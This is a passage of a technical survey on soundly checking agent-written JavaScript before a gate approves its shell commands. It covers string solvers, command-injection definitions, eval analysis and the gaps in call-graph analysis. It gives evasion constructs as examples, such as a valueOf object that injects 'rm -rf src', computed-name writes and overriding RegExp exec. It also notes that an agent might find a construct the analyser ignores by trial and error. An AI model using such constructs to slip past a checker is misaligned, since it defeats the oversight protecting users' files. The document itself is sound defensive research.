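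Current general-purpose solvers don't need a length limit either. *OSTRICH2* (Hague, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists HAMPI among the tools that are no longer actively maintained. The solver it presents, also called OSTRICH2, passes regular constraints forwards and backwards through string operations. Suppose the git program adds a single file and its test on the name lacks the anchors `^` and `$`. The solver can work backwards from the commands outside *G* to the set of names that would produce one, then intersect this set with the names that pass the test. One solution is `a;`, which gives the command `git add src/a;.js`. With the anchors restored, the intersection is empty, which proves that no name of any length can cause a violation.

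OSTRICH2's method is complete in principle for *straight-line* constraints, where each variable is defined once in terms of earlier variables and the solver can compute every operation backwards on regular languages. A single path through a program usually has this form once the loops are unrolled. The solver can therefore cover names of every length, but only for a chosen number of loop passes. Approving the git program also requires a description of the whole loop, such as the one widening produces.

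Solvers have become fast on standard benchmarks. At the 2024 solver competition, Z3-Noodler solved 32,195 of 32,659 string problems with a limit of 20 minutes each, and cvc5 solved 30,457 (SMT-COMP, *QF_Strings (Single Query Track)*, 2024). Hague and colleagues ran OSTRICH2 on a random sample of 2,000 benchmark problems with a one-minute limit and found it competitive with other current solvers, especially on problems with no solution. Unlike Z3-Noodler, OSTRICH2 supports replacing every occurrence of a piece of text, which programs often do to escape special characters. It also handles most features of JavaScript's regular expressions.

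Good solvers can time out even on small problems. SMT-LIB includes one with a single assertion and three unknowns. At the 2025 competition, cvc5, OSTRICH and Z3-alpha each ran on it for 20 minutes without finding an answer, while Z3-Noodler proved in under half a second that it had no solution. A gate would have to treat a timeout as a failed check, though it could run several solvers at once. Gao and Yao (2026), in *Learning Splitting Heuristics for Parallel String Solvers*, instead trained a model to predict how best to divide one problem among processor cores. With 32 threads, two solvers ran on average 1.44 and 1.59 times as fast with the model as with their built-in rules for dividing the work.

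Theory also limits what solvers can guarantee. According to *The Diophantine Problem with constraints in some free-by-cyclic groups* (2026), it was still a major open question in October 2026 whether any algorithm can decide all string equations with linear conditions on the lengths. The problem of combining string equations with context-free grammars is known to be undecidable. *Visibly Pushdown Languages in Groups* (2026) notes that this is true even for a restricted class in which each character determines whether the parser's stack grows or shrinks, as brackets do.

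### Conforming is not the same as harmless

The command `git add src/keys.js` fits the strict allowed grammar. If that file contains passwords, the command puts them into the next snapshot of the code, and another permitted command may later publish that snapshot. The inclusion test checks only the form of each string separately, not the file's contents or the combined effect of the commands.

A conforming string can also have a structure that the program's author didn't intend. Suppose a looser policy permits `git add[a-z0-9_./ -]*`, and the program checks each file name against `/^[a-z0-9_./ -]+$/`. The inclusion test passes. But the name `x.js keys.txt src/y` also passes the program's check, and produces this command:

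```
git add src/x.js keys.txt src/y.js
```

The author meant to insert one name, but git receives three paths, one of them outside `src`.

In 2006, Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, gave a formal definition that covers such cases. It uses the *parse tree*, which shows how a grammar divides a string into nested parts. The person who sets the policy chooses a set *U* of grammar symbols that inserted text may form, such as a number or a file name. A string built from constants and input is a command injection attack if two conditions hold:

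- The whole string has a valid parse tree.
- For at least one inserted piece of text, no node of the tree both carries a symbol from *U* and covers exactly that piece.

Their example is a database query that ends in `cardtype=` followed by user input. The input `2` is a complete number. The input `2 OR 1=1` also gives a valid query, which returns every stored card number, but its parts belong to different branches of the tree. The `2` completes the comparison with `cardtype`, and `OR 1=1` adds an alternative to that comparison. Similarly, the file name inserted in the git command begins in the middle of one path and ends in the middle of another.

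The first condition excludes strings that don't parse, because the receiver wouldn't execute them. Su and Wassermann's tool, SQLCheck, blocks those strings too. It surrounds each input with markers, lets the program build its query, and parses the result with a grammar that allows markers only around a complete symbol from *U*. If the query parses, the tool removes the markers and passes the query on.

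In tests on five web applications, each with a PHP and a JSP version, SQLCheck blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate queries for each language, taking about three milliseconds per query. The attacks came from published sources and weren't designed to defeat this tool. An attacker who guessed the random four-letter markers could have got past the tested version. The definition also applies to shell commands, but the experiments covered only database queries.

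SQLCheck examines finished queries at run time. A static check could add the same markers to both languages in the inclusion test. With ⟦ and ⟧ as markers and F for the names that the program accepts, the strict test for the git fragment would compare these patterns:

```
output:   git add( src/⟦F⟧\.js)*
allowed:  git add( src/⟦[a-z0-9_-]+⟧\.js)+
```

If F is regular, both languages are still regular, so the algorithm doesn't change. For context-free document languages, Doh, Kim and Schmidt extended abstract parsing to detect injection, according to a summary in Kansas State University's *2012 Technical Reports*.

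Su and Wassermann's definition assumes that the constant parts of a string express what the programmer intended, so a query that deletes a needed table doesn't count as an attack if the programmer wrote it by mistake. That is reasonable for a web application whose developers are trusted and whose visitors are not. When an agent writes the generator program, the constants are untrusted too, so the allowed grammar has to restrict them even if every inserted value is exactly one file name.

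## JavaScript features that make a string unknown

The exact result for the git fragment assumes that `files` contains only strings, that the regular-expression test follows the language standard, and that no other code changes `cmd` before it reaches `run`. JavaScript guarantees none of this, so an analysis that can't establish these points from the program has to enlarge its description of the command, often to "any string".

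### Numbers in an address

This program fetches one page of a list, and `get` is its sink:

```
let url = "https://api.example.com/items?page=";
url += page;
get(url);
```

If the grammar requires digits after `page=`, it isn't enough for the analysis to establish that `page` is a number, because JavaScript doesn't convert every number to a string of only digits. It converts 10²¹ to `1e+21`, one half to `0.5`, and one divided by zero to `Infinity`. A failed conversion such as `Number("two")` gives NaN, and the program then requests `page=NaN`.

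Arceri and colleagues define a transfer function for this step. It turns an unknown integer into an automaton for digits with an optional sign, and NaN into the text `NaN`. Their small language has no other numbers, so an analysis of real JavaScript needs a larger pattern:

```
page:          any number
text of page:  NaN|-?Infinity|-?[0-9]+(\.[0-9]+)?(e[+-][0-9]+)?
```

The inclusion test then correctly fails. The program can repair the fault by rejecting bad values before the concatenation:

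```
if (!Number.isInteger(page) || page < 1 || page > 500) throw Error();
```

An analysis that tracks numbers as intervals and models `Number.isInteger` can then describe `page` as a whole number from 1 to 500, which leaves 500 possible addresses.

### A variable with several types

The `+` operator adds two numbers but joins text if either side is a string. So `page + 1` is 3 if `page` is the number 2, and `21` if it is the string `2`. The analysis therefore has to track types, and one variable can have different types on different runs:

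```
let page = 1;
if (showAll) page = "all";
url += page;
```

The simplest way to combine the domains for integers, Booleans and strings is a *coalesced sum*, which puts them side by side under a new top element. Below that element, each description covers only one type, so joining the integer 1 with the string `all` gives the top element, "any value", and the analysis can no longer determine the address.

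Arceri and colleagues use a Cartesian product instead. Each variable has a separate component for every type, and a join works on each component separately:

| | Integer | Boolean | String | NaN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `page` before the `if` | 1 | none | none | no |
| `page` after the `if` | 1 | none | `all` | no |
| `page + 1` after the `if` | 2 | none | `all1` | no |

To append `page` to the address, the analysis converts each component to text and joins the results, so the address can end only in `1` or `all`.

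Kashyap and colleagues also use a tuple, but add components for null, undefined and references to objects. They use information from each component to refine the others, as in a reduced product.

A gate shouldn't copy the small language's conversion rules unchanged. That language converts any text that isn't a plain integer to NaN, but JavaScript converts `0x10` to 16 and the empty string to 0, so the rule misses values a JavaScript program can produce.

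### An object that passes the test

The git fragment converts `f` to text twice, once for the test and once for the concatenation. If `f` is an object, the two texts can differ:

```
const f = {
  toString() { return "app"; },
  valueOf() { return "x; rm -rf src; echo "; }
};
```

The regular-expression test calls `toString`, which returns `app`, and the test passes. But the `+` operator calls `valueOf` first, so the shell receives `git add src/x; rm -rf src; echo .js`. Kashyap and colleagues list implicit conversions that can run code the program defines among the difficulties of JavaScript. If `f` may be an object, the test does not constrain the text that `+` produces, so a sound analysis must describe that text as "any string".

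The program can avoid the problem by converting `f` once, then testing and using the result:

```
const s = String(f);                          // s: any string
if (!/^[a-z0-9_-]+$/.test(s)) throw Error();  // s: [a-z0-9_-]+
cmd += " src/" + s + ".js";
```

`String(f)` may still call the object's `toString`, and the analysis must account for whatever else that method does. But `s` is now a plain string, which can't change between the test and the concatenation.

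Ordinary input rarely causes this problem. JSON can't contain functions, for example, so an attacker who controls only a JSON file can't supply such an object, although whoever writes the generator program can.

### Computed property names

A JavaScript object maps names to values, and a program can compute the name:

```
const job = { cmd: "git status" };  // job.cmd: git status
job[key] = value;                   // job.cmd: git status, or value
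run(job.cmd);
```

If the analysis can't determine `key` in `job[key] = value`, it has to join `value` to the description of every property of `job`. If `value` is also unknown, `job.cmd` becomes "any string", even though no line assigns to it by name.

Reading `job[key]` can also return an inherited property. According to Madsen and Andreasen, an ordinary object inherits around ten properties, and an array about twenty more.

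Two computed names in a row do the most damage:

```
o[p][q] = value;
```

If `p` can be `__proto__`, then `o[p]` can be the object that almost all others inherit from. If `q` is also unknown, `value` may be written to any of that object's properties, so this one line can affect the description of nearly every object in the program. Such accesses are common enough to matter, since Madsen and Andreasen cite a study of running JavaScript programs in which 8.3% of property reads and 10.3% of property writes used a computed name.

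A string domain that can rule out names like `__proto__` limits the damage. The program can also restrict the name itself:

```
if (key !== "dir" && key !== "label") throw Error();
```

After this test, `key` is one of two strings, and the write leaves `job.cmd` as `git status`.

### Redefined built-in functions

Even the regular-expression test is open to change, because a program can replace most of JavaScript's built-in functions:

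```
RegExp.prototype.exec = () => [];
```

The built-in `test` method calls `exec` and treats any object it returns as a match. After this line, every such test passes, so the description of a name that has passed the test in the git fragment widens from `[a-z0-9_-]+` to "any string". A program can replace `String` in the same way, which would undo the repair above.

An analyser can account for programs that replace built-in functions by treating those functions as ordinary property values. Kashyap and colleagues set up the built-in objects before the analysed program starts, as a JavaScript engine does. The drawback is that a write like `o[p][q] = value` may then replace `exec`, after which the analyser cannot use any test in the program to narrow a string's possible values.

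The environment that runs the program can instead freeze the built-in objects first. Assigning to `exec` then has no effect or raises an error, so the analysis can rely on the standard definition.

### Callbacks and modules

Programs often pass a function to a library, which calls it later:

```
let cmd = "git status";
readFile("names.txt", "utf8", (err, text) => { cmd = "git add " + text; });
setTimeout(() => run(cmd), 100);
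```

The command depends on whether the file is read within a tenth of a second. If the file doesn't exist, `text` is undefined and the command may be `git add undefined`. A sound analysis assumes that the two callbacks can run in either order, so it describes the command as "`git status`, or `git add` followed by anything". An analyser that doesn't recognise that `readFile` calls the function passed to it would find only `git status`. Waiting for the file with `await` before building the command fixes the order, and a test on `text` can then narrow the set of possible commands.

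A module name can also come from a computation:

```
const tool = require("./tools/" + name);
run(tool.command());
```

If the string analysis narrows `name` to `git` or `npm`, it can analyse both files and join the results. If `name` is unknown, the path passed to `require` may contain `../` and lead to almost any file. That file's code runs as soon as it loads and can change any object it can reach. The analysis must then treat the command as "any string" and discard much of what it had inferred about shared objects. Writing a separate `require` with a fixed name for each permitted module avoids this.

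### Text from files, the network or a model

An agent's script may ask a language model for a file name:

```
const name = await ask("Which file should I add? Reply with the name only.");
```

The prompt doesn't restrict what comes back, so `name` is "any string", as it would be if it came from a file or a web server. Such text is easier to handle than the earlier cases because, once the program holds it as a plain string, a test against `[a-z0-9_-]+` narrows the description to that pattern without the analysis having to model the source.

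The program must store the text and use the stored copy:

```
if (!/^[a-z0-9_-]+$/.test(read("name.txt"))) throw Error();
run("git add src/" + read("name.txt") + ".js");
```

Another process can change the file between the two reads, so the second call again returns "any string".

### Returning "any string" or ignoring the feature

A sound analyser that can't resolve a feature returns "any string", so the inclusion test fails. *A Hybrid Information Flow Analysis Framework for Android Hybrid Apps* (2026) applies the same principle to phone apps that send JavaScript to an embedded browser. If the analysis can't determine the script, it assumes the script could do anything "instead of inventing a script".

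Many practical analysers ignore features that make a string unknown, to preserve precision. For JavaScript, *In Defense of Soundiness* lists dynamic code loading, computed property names and data that passes through a web page's document among the usual omissions.

*Reducing Static Analysis Unsoundness with Approximate Interpretation* (Laursen, Xu and Møller, 2024) describes the same division among existing tools. TAJS and SAFE model computed names conservatively and don't scale to large real-world programs. WALA and JAM ignore names they can't determine, so they scale better but miss calls.

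Ignoring such names is tolerable in a bug finder but not in a gate, as this program shows:

```
const job = { cmd: "git status" };
job[["c", "m", "d"].join("")] = "rm -rf src";
run(job.cmd);
```

Suppose two analysers lack a rule for `join`. One ignores the write and reports that only `git status` can reach the sink, so the inclusion test passes and the program deletes the source directory when it runs. The sound analyser adds `rm -rf src` to the possible values of every property, so the test fails with a witness the program can actually emit.

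An untrusted author needs only one construct that the analyser ignores, so a low miss rate on ordinary code offers little protection. Even without intending harm, an agent that keeps rewriting a rejected program until it passes the check could find such a construct by trial and error.

An analyser designed to be sound can still have soundness bugs. While writing down JavaScript's exact behaviour, Kashyap and colleagues found previously unknown ones in TAJS, including some in its handling of `try`, `catch` and `finally`. They tested their own definition against Firefox's JavaScript engine on more than a million programs, most of them randomly generated. But their analyser, JSAI, covers the 1999 edition of the language, with a few extensions and without `eval`. That edition lacks `await`, which agents use very often.

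### How many calls analysers miss

Most measurements concern *call graphs*, which record the functions that each call in a program may invoke. If an analyser misses a call, it may also miss any string operations in the function invoked. *Recall* is the share of calls seen in real runs that the static call graph contains. None of the studies below measured how often a forbidden command would get past a check, so they show only the general size of the gaps.

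*Call Me Maybe* (Bhuiyan, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 popular JavaScript libraries and found that CodeQL, a widely used analyser, left 60% of call sites unresolved. It also cites a recall of 62% for WALA. The paper's own tool, Graphia, trains a neural network to rank the functions that an unresolved call might invoke. It put the right function first in 42% of cases and among the top five in 72%. The ranking can help a person audit code, but it doesn't rule out the lower-ranked functions, so a gate still has to account for them.

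*Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) compares how functions move through a running program with how the static analysis predicted they would move, to find where the analysis missed a movement. According to Laursen and colleagues, the paper identified computed property names as the main cause of missed calls.

Even well-regarded libraries make heavy use of computed property names. Express, a popular web server library, creates its `get`, `post` and `put` methods in a loop over a list of names, then copies them to another object. When Laursen and colleagues ran the analyser FAST without its handwritten library descriptions on a seven-line Express server, it found 17 of the 138 calls that actually occurred.

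### Filling the gaps from real runs

Running the code can reveal names and functions that static analysis can't determine. *Practical Blended Taint Analysis for JavaScript* (Wei and Ryder, 2013) applied an early version of this idea, called *blended analysis*, to twelve popular websites. A tester used each site in a modified browser that recorded the calls, the objects created and any code generated at run time. A static analysis then examined the recorded code, leaving out branches that hadn't run, and looked for untrusted data reaching sensitive operations.

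| Analysis | Real violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | 13 | 1 |
| Static, with libraries | 5 | 3 |
| Static, without libraries | 3 | 2 |

The static analysis with libraries exceeded its ten-minute limit on 108 of 263 pages, while the blended analysis finished on all of them. Of the seven violations that only the blended analysis found, four involved dynamic features that the static analyses couldn't handle. Wei and Ryder themselves call the method "practical but unsafe", because it covers only behaviour that occurred in the recorded runs. An author can easily exploit this:

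```
if (new Date().getDay() === 0) cmd = "rm -rf src";
```

The condition is true only on Sundays. If every recorded run took place on a weekday, the analysis would discard the branch.

Laursen and colleagues developed *approximate interpretation*, which doesn't depend on a tester reaching the relevant code:

1. The tool runs each module, then calls the functions it discovers there that haven't yet run.
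2. It passes a placeholder object for unknown arguments. Calling the placeholder does nothing and returns the placeholder again, so execution can continue.
3. It replaces functions that touch files, the network or other programs with harmless substitutes, which call any callbacks they receive.
4. When the code writes to a computed property, the tool records where the program created the object and the value, along with the property's name.
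5. A conventional static analysis, which would otherwise ignore the write, adds these records as hints.

They tested the method on 36 projects for which they could compare the results with calls recorded during the projects' own tests:

| Project | Recall without hints | Recall with hints |
|---|---|---|
| connect | 40.1% | 98.0% |
| express | 71.9% | 99.3% |
| typedi | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| kraken-js | 37.1% | 41.6% |
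| Average of all 36 | 75.9% | 88.1% |

The hints took an average of 4.5 seconds per program to collect and barely reduced precision. They helped little with kraken-js, where the analysis missed entire modules because their names were computed. Only six of the 36 projects reached 100%, and the comparison covered only calls that the test suites triggered. In the wider set of 141 programs, the tool reached 60% of the functions. The hints are a large improvement for finding vulnerabilities, but a gate that relied on them would still approve programs on incomplete information.

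A hint can support a guarantee if the program enforces it. Kashyap and colleagues mention this approach for `eval`: assume something about what will happen at run time, then modify the program to check the assumption. It carries over to computed names. If every observed run wrote to the property `label`, the checker can insert this line before the write:

```
if (key !== "label") throw Error();
```

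The analysis may now treat `key` as the constant `label`. If the observation was incomplete, the program stops before the write, so the run fails without emitting an unchecked command.

Another response is to find the troublesome code and rewrite it. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) describes a system that does this for three Java analysers. A language model proposes a cause for each missed call, and the system accepts the proposal only if a check at run time, a small test program and a new warning inside the analyser all support it. Some of the causes are mundane. For example, the analyser OPAL can't resolve a class loaded by name if the name is in a variable, even one that always holds `Target`.

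The resulting warnings flagged 74% to 92% of the missed calls in programs new to the system. Rafieian and colleagues then gave the reports to a coding agent, which removed 30 of 47 problematic patterns while preserving what the programs did. For a gate, the rewriting is more promising than the warnings, because 8% to 26% of the missed calls produced no warning, and any of them could hide a forbidden command. If a rewrite fails, a sound analyser still rejects the program.

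## Code built from strings: eval and its relatives

JavaScript's `eval` parses a string as program code and executes it immediately. Suppose a program reads the string `code` from a file:

```
let cmd = "git status";
eval(code);
run(cmd);
```

If an unknown string reaches `run`, one inclusion test fails, but the analysis can still identify every statement in the program. It can't even list the program's sinks if the string reaches `eval`, because the evaluated code can assign a new command to `cmd`, replace the function `run`, or call `run` with a command that appears nowhere in the source. Any *string-to-code statement*, meaning one that executes a string as program code, causes this problem.

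### A counter that eval never touches

Arceri and Mastroeni (2020), in *Analyzing Dynamic Code*, illustrate the loss with a short loop:

```
x = 1;
a = 1;
y = "a++;";
while (x < 10) {
  y = y + y;
  eval(y);
  x++;
}
```

The string `y` doubles on every pass, so the first pass executes `a++;` twice and the ninth executes it 512 times. At the end, `a` is 1023. The variable `x` counts the passes and is always between 1 and 9 at the start of the loop body. Without the call to `eval`, any interval analysis would find that range.

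If the analysis has to assume that `eval` can do anything, `x` may hold any value after the first pass. The loop test still shows that `x` is below 10 when the body starts, but the analysis no longer has a lower bound for it. It also can't prove that the loop ends, since the evaluated code might keep resetting `x`. `y` may hold any value too, so from the second pass on the analysis can't determine what `eval` receives.

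All of this is unnecessary, because the evaluated code never mentions `x`. But to use that fact, the analysis has to work out what code `y` can contain.

### What websites used eval for

In *The Eval that Men Do*, Richards, Hammer and colleagues recorded how popular websites used `eval` in March 2011. They modified WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, to save every string passed to `eval` and track where it came from. They used the 100 most popular sites by hand for one to five minutes each. For the 10,000 most popular, the browser loaded each page and recorded it for 30 seconds, once without interaction and once with a random click every second.

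The recordings contain 550,358 calls and 337 megabytes of strings. Of the top 100 sites, 82% used `eval`, and half of the 10,000 sites used it when their pages loaded. On the sites used by hand, about two thirds of the strings had fewer than 64 characters.

A simple pattern matcher sorted the strings by what they did. On the sites used by hand, 76% of the strings fell into categories that ordinary JavaScript could mostly replace, for example:

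| Purpose | With `eval` | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Read data in JSON format | `eval("(" + text + ")")` | `JSON.parse(text)` |
| Read a property with a computed name | `eval("foo." + name)` | `foo[name]` |
| Set a property with a computed name | `eval("control." + type + " = func;")` | `control[type] = func;` |

The first replacement, `JSON.parse`, suits a gate particularly well because it only builds data and raises an error if the text isn't valid JSON. A checker could therefore require it without proving that `text` is always JSON, since any other text would stop the program before unknown code runs. The requirement would also break some working programs, because developers often wrote almost-JSON such as `{foo:0}`, which `eval` accepts and `JSON.parse` doesn't.

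The other two replacements leave a computed property name in the code. This can still ruin an analysis, but a name is far easier to narrow down than a whole program.

Some `eval` calls were unnecessary. The German news site heute.de used `eval` where a single assignment would have done the same job. It stored the version number of a browser plug-in, created ten variables to record whether the number was 2, 3 and so on up to 11, and then used `eval` in a loop to read nine of them and recover the number.

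Richards and colleagues had hoped to show that other features could replace `eval` entirely, but concluded that their data didn't support this. Some sites used it to load libraries, and many of the remaining strings had no common pattern. The typical call still did much less than the worst case an analysis must assume. Only 7% to 8% of calls modified global variables. The kind of string passed at a given call site was also usually predictable, since only 399 of nearly 28,000 call sites received strings from more than one category.

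The mix of strings passed to `eval` has probably changed since 2011, when `JSON.parse` was new and JSON and its close variants made up as much as 37% of them. The study also covered only code running in web pages, which may use `eval` quite differently from an agent's script.

A checker that looks only for `eval` would miss most uses of code built from strings. Richards and colleagues found seven other routes from text to code, which together were used more often than ordinary calls to `eval`. One is calling `eval` under another name, which runs the code with access to global variables only. The `Function` constructor builds a function from strings, and browsers let `setTimeout` and `setInterval` run a string later. The other three insert or change scripts in a web page. On the sites the researchers browsed by hand, `Function` was the most frequent of all. A script that runs outside a browser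 has no page to write scripts into, so its checker has fewer routes to cover.

### Removing eval automatically

*Remedying the Eval that Men Do* (Jensen, Jonsson and Møller, 2012) presents a tool that replaces calls to `eval` with equivalent ordinary code. To replace a call, the tool must first determine the string passed to it, which requires analysing code that may depend on earlier `eval` calls. The tool therefore replaces each call during its data-flow analysis, as soon as it determines the string, so that the analysis can continue through the new code.

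Jensen and colleagues tried this on a small collection of patterns from popular websites. The tool eliminated many nontrivial `eval` calls but could not eliminate others. According to Arceri and Mastroeni, it can replace a call only if the analysis finds that the argument is constant, and in practice it handles just one level of `eval` inside `eval`.

Malware rarely meets that condition. Arceri and Mastroeni examined 192 samples of JavaScript malware from 2017 and found calls to `eval` in at least 53% of them. Automatic removal would have failed on all 121 calls they detected, because each received a string that the program had assembled with loops or string operations.

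### Analysing the code inside the string

Arceri and Mastroeni's own analyser doesn't need a constant. It treats the evaluated code as one more value to approximate, then analyses the approximation. In the loop above, it would handle the call `eval(y)` like this:

1. The string analysis computes an automaton for `y`, using the automata domain and its widening. The result is `(a\+\+;)+`, one or more copies of `a++;`.
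2. The analyser extracts the part of this language that is executable, meaning the strings that parse as programs. Here every string does.
3. It turns the executable part into a *control-flow graph*, whose nodes are points in a program and whose edges are statements or tests. The graph must contain every execution that any of the strings could cause, and it may contain others.
4. The analyser calls itself on this graph, starting from what it knows about the variables at that point. When the call returns, it continues with the statement after `eval`.

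For `y`, the graph needs only two nodes:

```
1 -a++-> 2
2 -a++-> 2     (the evaluated code may end at 2)
```

On the first pass, `a` and `x` are both 1. The recursive call finds that `a` is at least 2 and `x` is still 1. Since no edge in the graph changes `x`, the analysis of the outer loop finds that `x` ranges from 1 to 9. But it finds only a lower bound for `a`, because the graph doesn't record how many copies of `a++;` the string contains.

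The second step needs more care in full JavaScript. If a string doesn't parse, `eval` throws an error without executing any of it, so leaving that string out of the graph loses no assignments. But the error can send the program into a `catch` block, and a sound analyser must follow that path too.

Imprecision in the string analysis also matters more here than at an ordinary sink, because if the analysis includes a string that the program can't produce, it treats that string as a statement the program might execute. For example, when the widening rule merges states with k = 3, the first widening of `y` gives exactly the repetition above, but with k = 2 the result also allows `aa++;`, which increments a different variable.

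To test the analyser, Arceri and Mastroeni compared it with TAJS on three kinds of `eval` call, with one example of each:

| Strings that can reach `eval` | TAJS | Arceri and Mastroeni's analyser |
|---|---|---|
| One constant | keeps the tracked variable | keeps it |
| A few possible strings | loses it | keeps a sound description |
| `x=x+1;` any number of times | loses it | keeps a sound description |

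The three short examples show that the method can work, but not how often it would succeed on real programs. The analyser covers only a small language with numbers, Booleans, strings, assignments, branches, loops and `eval`. The language has no functions or objects, so the analyser couldn't represent evaluated code that calls `run`. Arceri and Mastroeni describe the analyser as a proof of concept.

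When evaluated code contains further calls to `eval`, the analyser has to call itself again, possibly without end. *SEA* (Arceri, Dalla Preda and colleagues, 2017), which presents an earlier version of the analyser, discusses setting a maximum depth and notes that the analysis may then be unsound for programs that exceed it. It also suggests applying widening to the recursive calls themselves, which would keep the analysis sound at any depth. More crudely, a gate can assume that the first call beyond the limit can do anything. This is also sound, but it will usually mean rejecting the program.

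### When no finite graph exists

The graph for `a++;` is finite because the repeated text is a complete statement, so a loop can stand for any number of copies. In the next program, the repeated text is only part of a statement, and the initial value of `i` is unknown:

```
let s = "x=5";
for (; i < 3; i++) s += "5";
eval(s + ";");
```

The string analysis returns `x=5+;`, which covers `x=5;`, `x=55;`, `x=555;` and so on. Each is a different statement and would need its own edge, so the graph would be infinite. The original analyser instead returns the set of all strings, as if the program could have built any code.

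Mastroeni and Arceri (2021), in *Improving Dynamic Code Analysis by Code Abstraction*, repair this by letting one edge stand for a whole set of statements. Their algorithm first looks for cycles in the automaton. If the text on a cycle is a complete statement, the algorithm replaces the cycle with a loop around that statement. Otherwise it collapses the cycle into a single move labelled with a pattern, here a run of fives. It then starts from the automaton's first state, adds an edge for each complete statement it can read from there, and repeats this from every state it reaches. For the program above, the graph has just one edge:

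```
1 -x = 5, 55, 555, ...-> 2
```

In the paper, the loop around a complete statement is `while(true)`. An analyser that took this literally would treat everything after the call to `eval` as unreachable, because the loop never ends. An implementation therefore has to let the loop stop after any number of passes.

The analyser must still be able to represent the sets on the edges. If it tracks only whether each number is positive, negative or zero, it can't represent the set 5, 55, 555 and so on, so the method enlarges the edge to "`x` = some positive number". Mastroeni and Arceri require each edge to fit what the analysis can express, so that interpreting the edge loses no further information, and they prove that enlarging the sets in this way always produces edges that fit.

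The repaired analysis can no longer determine how many fives `x` contains, but it shows that the evaluated code changes only `x`. That is usually more important for a checker, because it leaves the description of `cmd` intact.

The method could also help with calls to `run` inside evaluated code:

```
eval('run("git add src/' + f + '.js")');
```

If a test has restricted `f` to `[a-z0-9_-]+`, each of the infinitely many possible programs is a single call to `run` with a different constant. One edge could represent all of them as a call with some string from `git add src/[a-z0-9_-]+\.js`, and the ordinary inclusion test could then check that language. If the program doesn't test `f`, a file name containing a quotation mark could end the inner string early and add statements to the program. Mastroeni and Arceri define their abstraction for string constants, but their language has no function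 calls, so representing the calls with one edge would extend their work.

The repair has limits even in the small language. The abstraction enlarges values but leaves variable names unchanged, so it doesn't help if the repeated text is part of a name. The imprecise widening that allowed `aa++;` also allows `aaa++;` and every longer name, so there are still infinitely many statements. The algorithm assumes that every string in the automaton is valid code, and the paper doesn't prove the algorithm sound. In 2021 the conversion to abstract graphs worked, but the analyser couldn't yet interpret the results.

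### Templates that keep their structure

Lester, Ong and Schäfer (2016), in *Information flow analysis for a dynamically typed language with staged metaprogramming*, doubt that analysing the strings directly will get far, because a program may build infinitely many. The `a++;` loop shows that this isn't always an obstacle, but the loop that builds `x=5`, `x=55` and so on shows why they worry. Their alternative starts from how programmers actually use `eval`. They usually take a template of code and insert smaller pieces into it:

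```
var y = "2";
eval("f(" + y + ")");
```

*Staged metaprogramming*, a technique known from the language Lisp, does the same with pieces of code instead of text. It uses three constructs. `box` turns an expression into a code value without executing it, `unbox` inserts a code value into a surrounding template, and `run` executes the finished code. (This `run` has nothing to do with the function that issues shell commands in the git fragment.) The example becomes:

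```
var y = box(2);
run(box(f(unbox(y))));
```

If `y` is `2); g(3`, the text version produces `f(2); g(3)`, which calls a second function. A code value is always a complete expression, so it can't close a bracket that it didn't open. The template's structure is visible in the source, and the analysis only has to determine which pieces can go into it.

Lester and colleagues built an analysis for a simplified JavaScript with these constructs. It determines which inputs can influence which results, for example whether a password can affect what a program sends out. They proved it sound and checked the key results in the proof assistant Coq. They also developed an automatic translation from `eval` to templates. The translation depends on which strings reach `eval`, so it alternates between analysing the program and translating more of it. For certain grammars, a parser can process the parts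 of a string in any order, and the translation uses this to parse each piece before the program joins them.

Their language leaves out assignments to variables, so the results don't carry over directly to programs like the git fragment. JavaScript doesn't have `box` and `unbox` either. But as Lester and colleagues note, the constructs behave much like defining and calling functions, apart from the rules for which variables the code can see. An agent can therefore often replace a template with a function:

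```
const job = (y) => f(y);
job(2);
```

The program now contains all its code before it starts, and an ordinary analysis can handle it.

### What a checker can do with eval

The simplest policy is to ban statements that turn strings into code. Searching the source can't enforce the ban alone, because a program can call `eval` without naming it. Arceri and Mastroeni found such implicit calls in at least 23% of the malware that used `eval`. The runtime can enforce the ban by making these statements raise an error. Browsers and Node.js both have settings for this, but the Node.js setting doesn't affect the `vm` module, which a gate would also have to block. The allowed grammar for shell commands must also exclude commands that pass code to a new interpreter, such as `node -e`.

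A ban at run time also makes the analysis easier. Because every call to `eval` raises an error, the analyser doesn't have to assume that the call could have any effect, and it can accept a program that includes a library with an `eval` in some branch that never runs. Programs that really need `eval` will fail partway through, perhaps after issuing some commands. This is probably a small problem for code that the agent writes itself, because the agent can use `JSON.parse`, a property access or a function from the start, or switch to one when the checker rejects the code. Existing libraries are harder to change, and an agent may not always manage to rewrite them, as the earlier experiment on Java programs showed.

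A checker could instead allow `eval` when its argument is constant. It could then replace the call with that code and analyse the program as usual, applying the same rule to any `eval` inside the code. This is sound, but it admits few of the calls that programs make. On the sites that Richards and colleagues used by hand, only about 600 of the 7,078 strings were constants from the source. More than 3,000 others came from joining constants and simple values, so a checker that accepted any small, known set of strings could admit more. The exception mainly helps with libraries and has little value for new code, where the agent could have written the constant code directly.

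Analysing unrestricted arguments would reject the fewest programs, but it requires by far the most work. It would mean extending Arceri and Mastroeni's method to functions, objects, errors and the other routes from text to code, and finishing the analysis of abstract graphs. Even then, a slightly imprecise automaton could introduce a spurious statement that overwrites `cmd` or calls `run` with a forbidden command, and the checker would reject a harmless program. That effort makes sense for studying malware, because the analyst can't ask the author to write the program differently, whereas a gate can send the program back to the agent.

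## Shell commands: the text is rewritten before it runs

The inclusion test compares a command's text with a grammar, but the shell rewrites that text before git runs. The shell replaces variables and file patterns and splits the text into words, then starts git with those words as its arguments. This rewriting, called *word expansion*, can turn permitted text into arguments that the grammar's author never meant to allow.

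### From text to arguments

The command `wc -l` counts the lines in the files named after it. Suppose a program hands the shell this text:

```
wc -l ~/todo.txt $lists "$name" *.md
```

The user's home directory is `/home/ana`. The variable `lists` holds `work.txt home.txt`, and `name` holds `to read.txt`. The current directory contains two files that end in `.md`, `a.md` and `b.md`. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems that The Open Group (2024) publishes, prescribes these steps:

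| Step | What changes | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text at unquoted spaces | the line becomes separate words | 6 |
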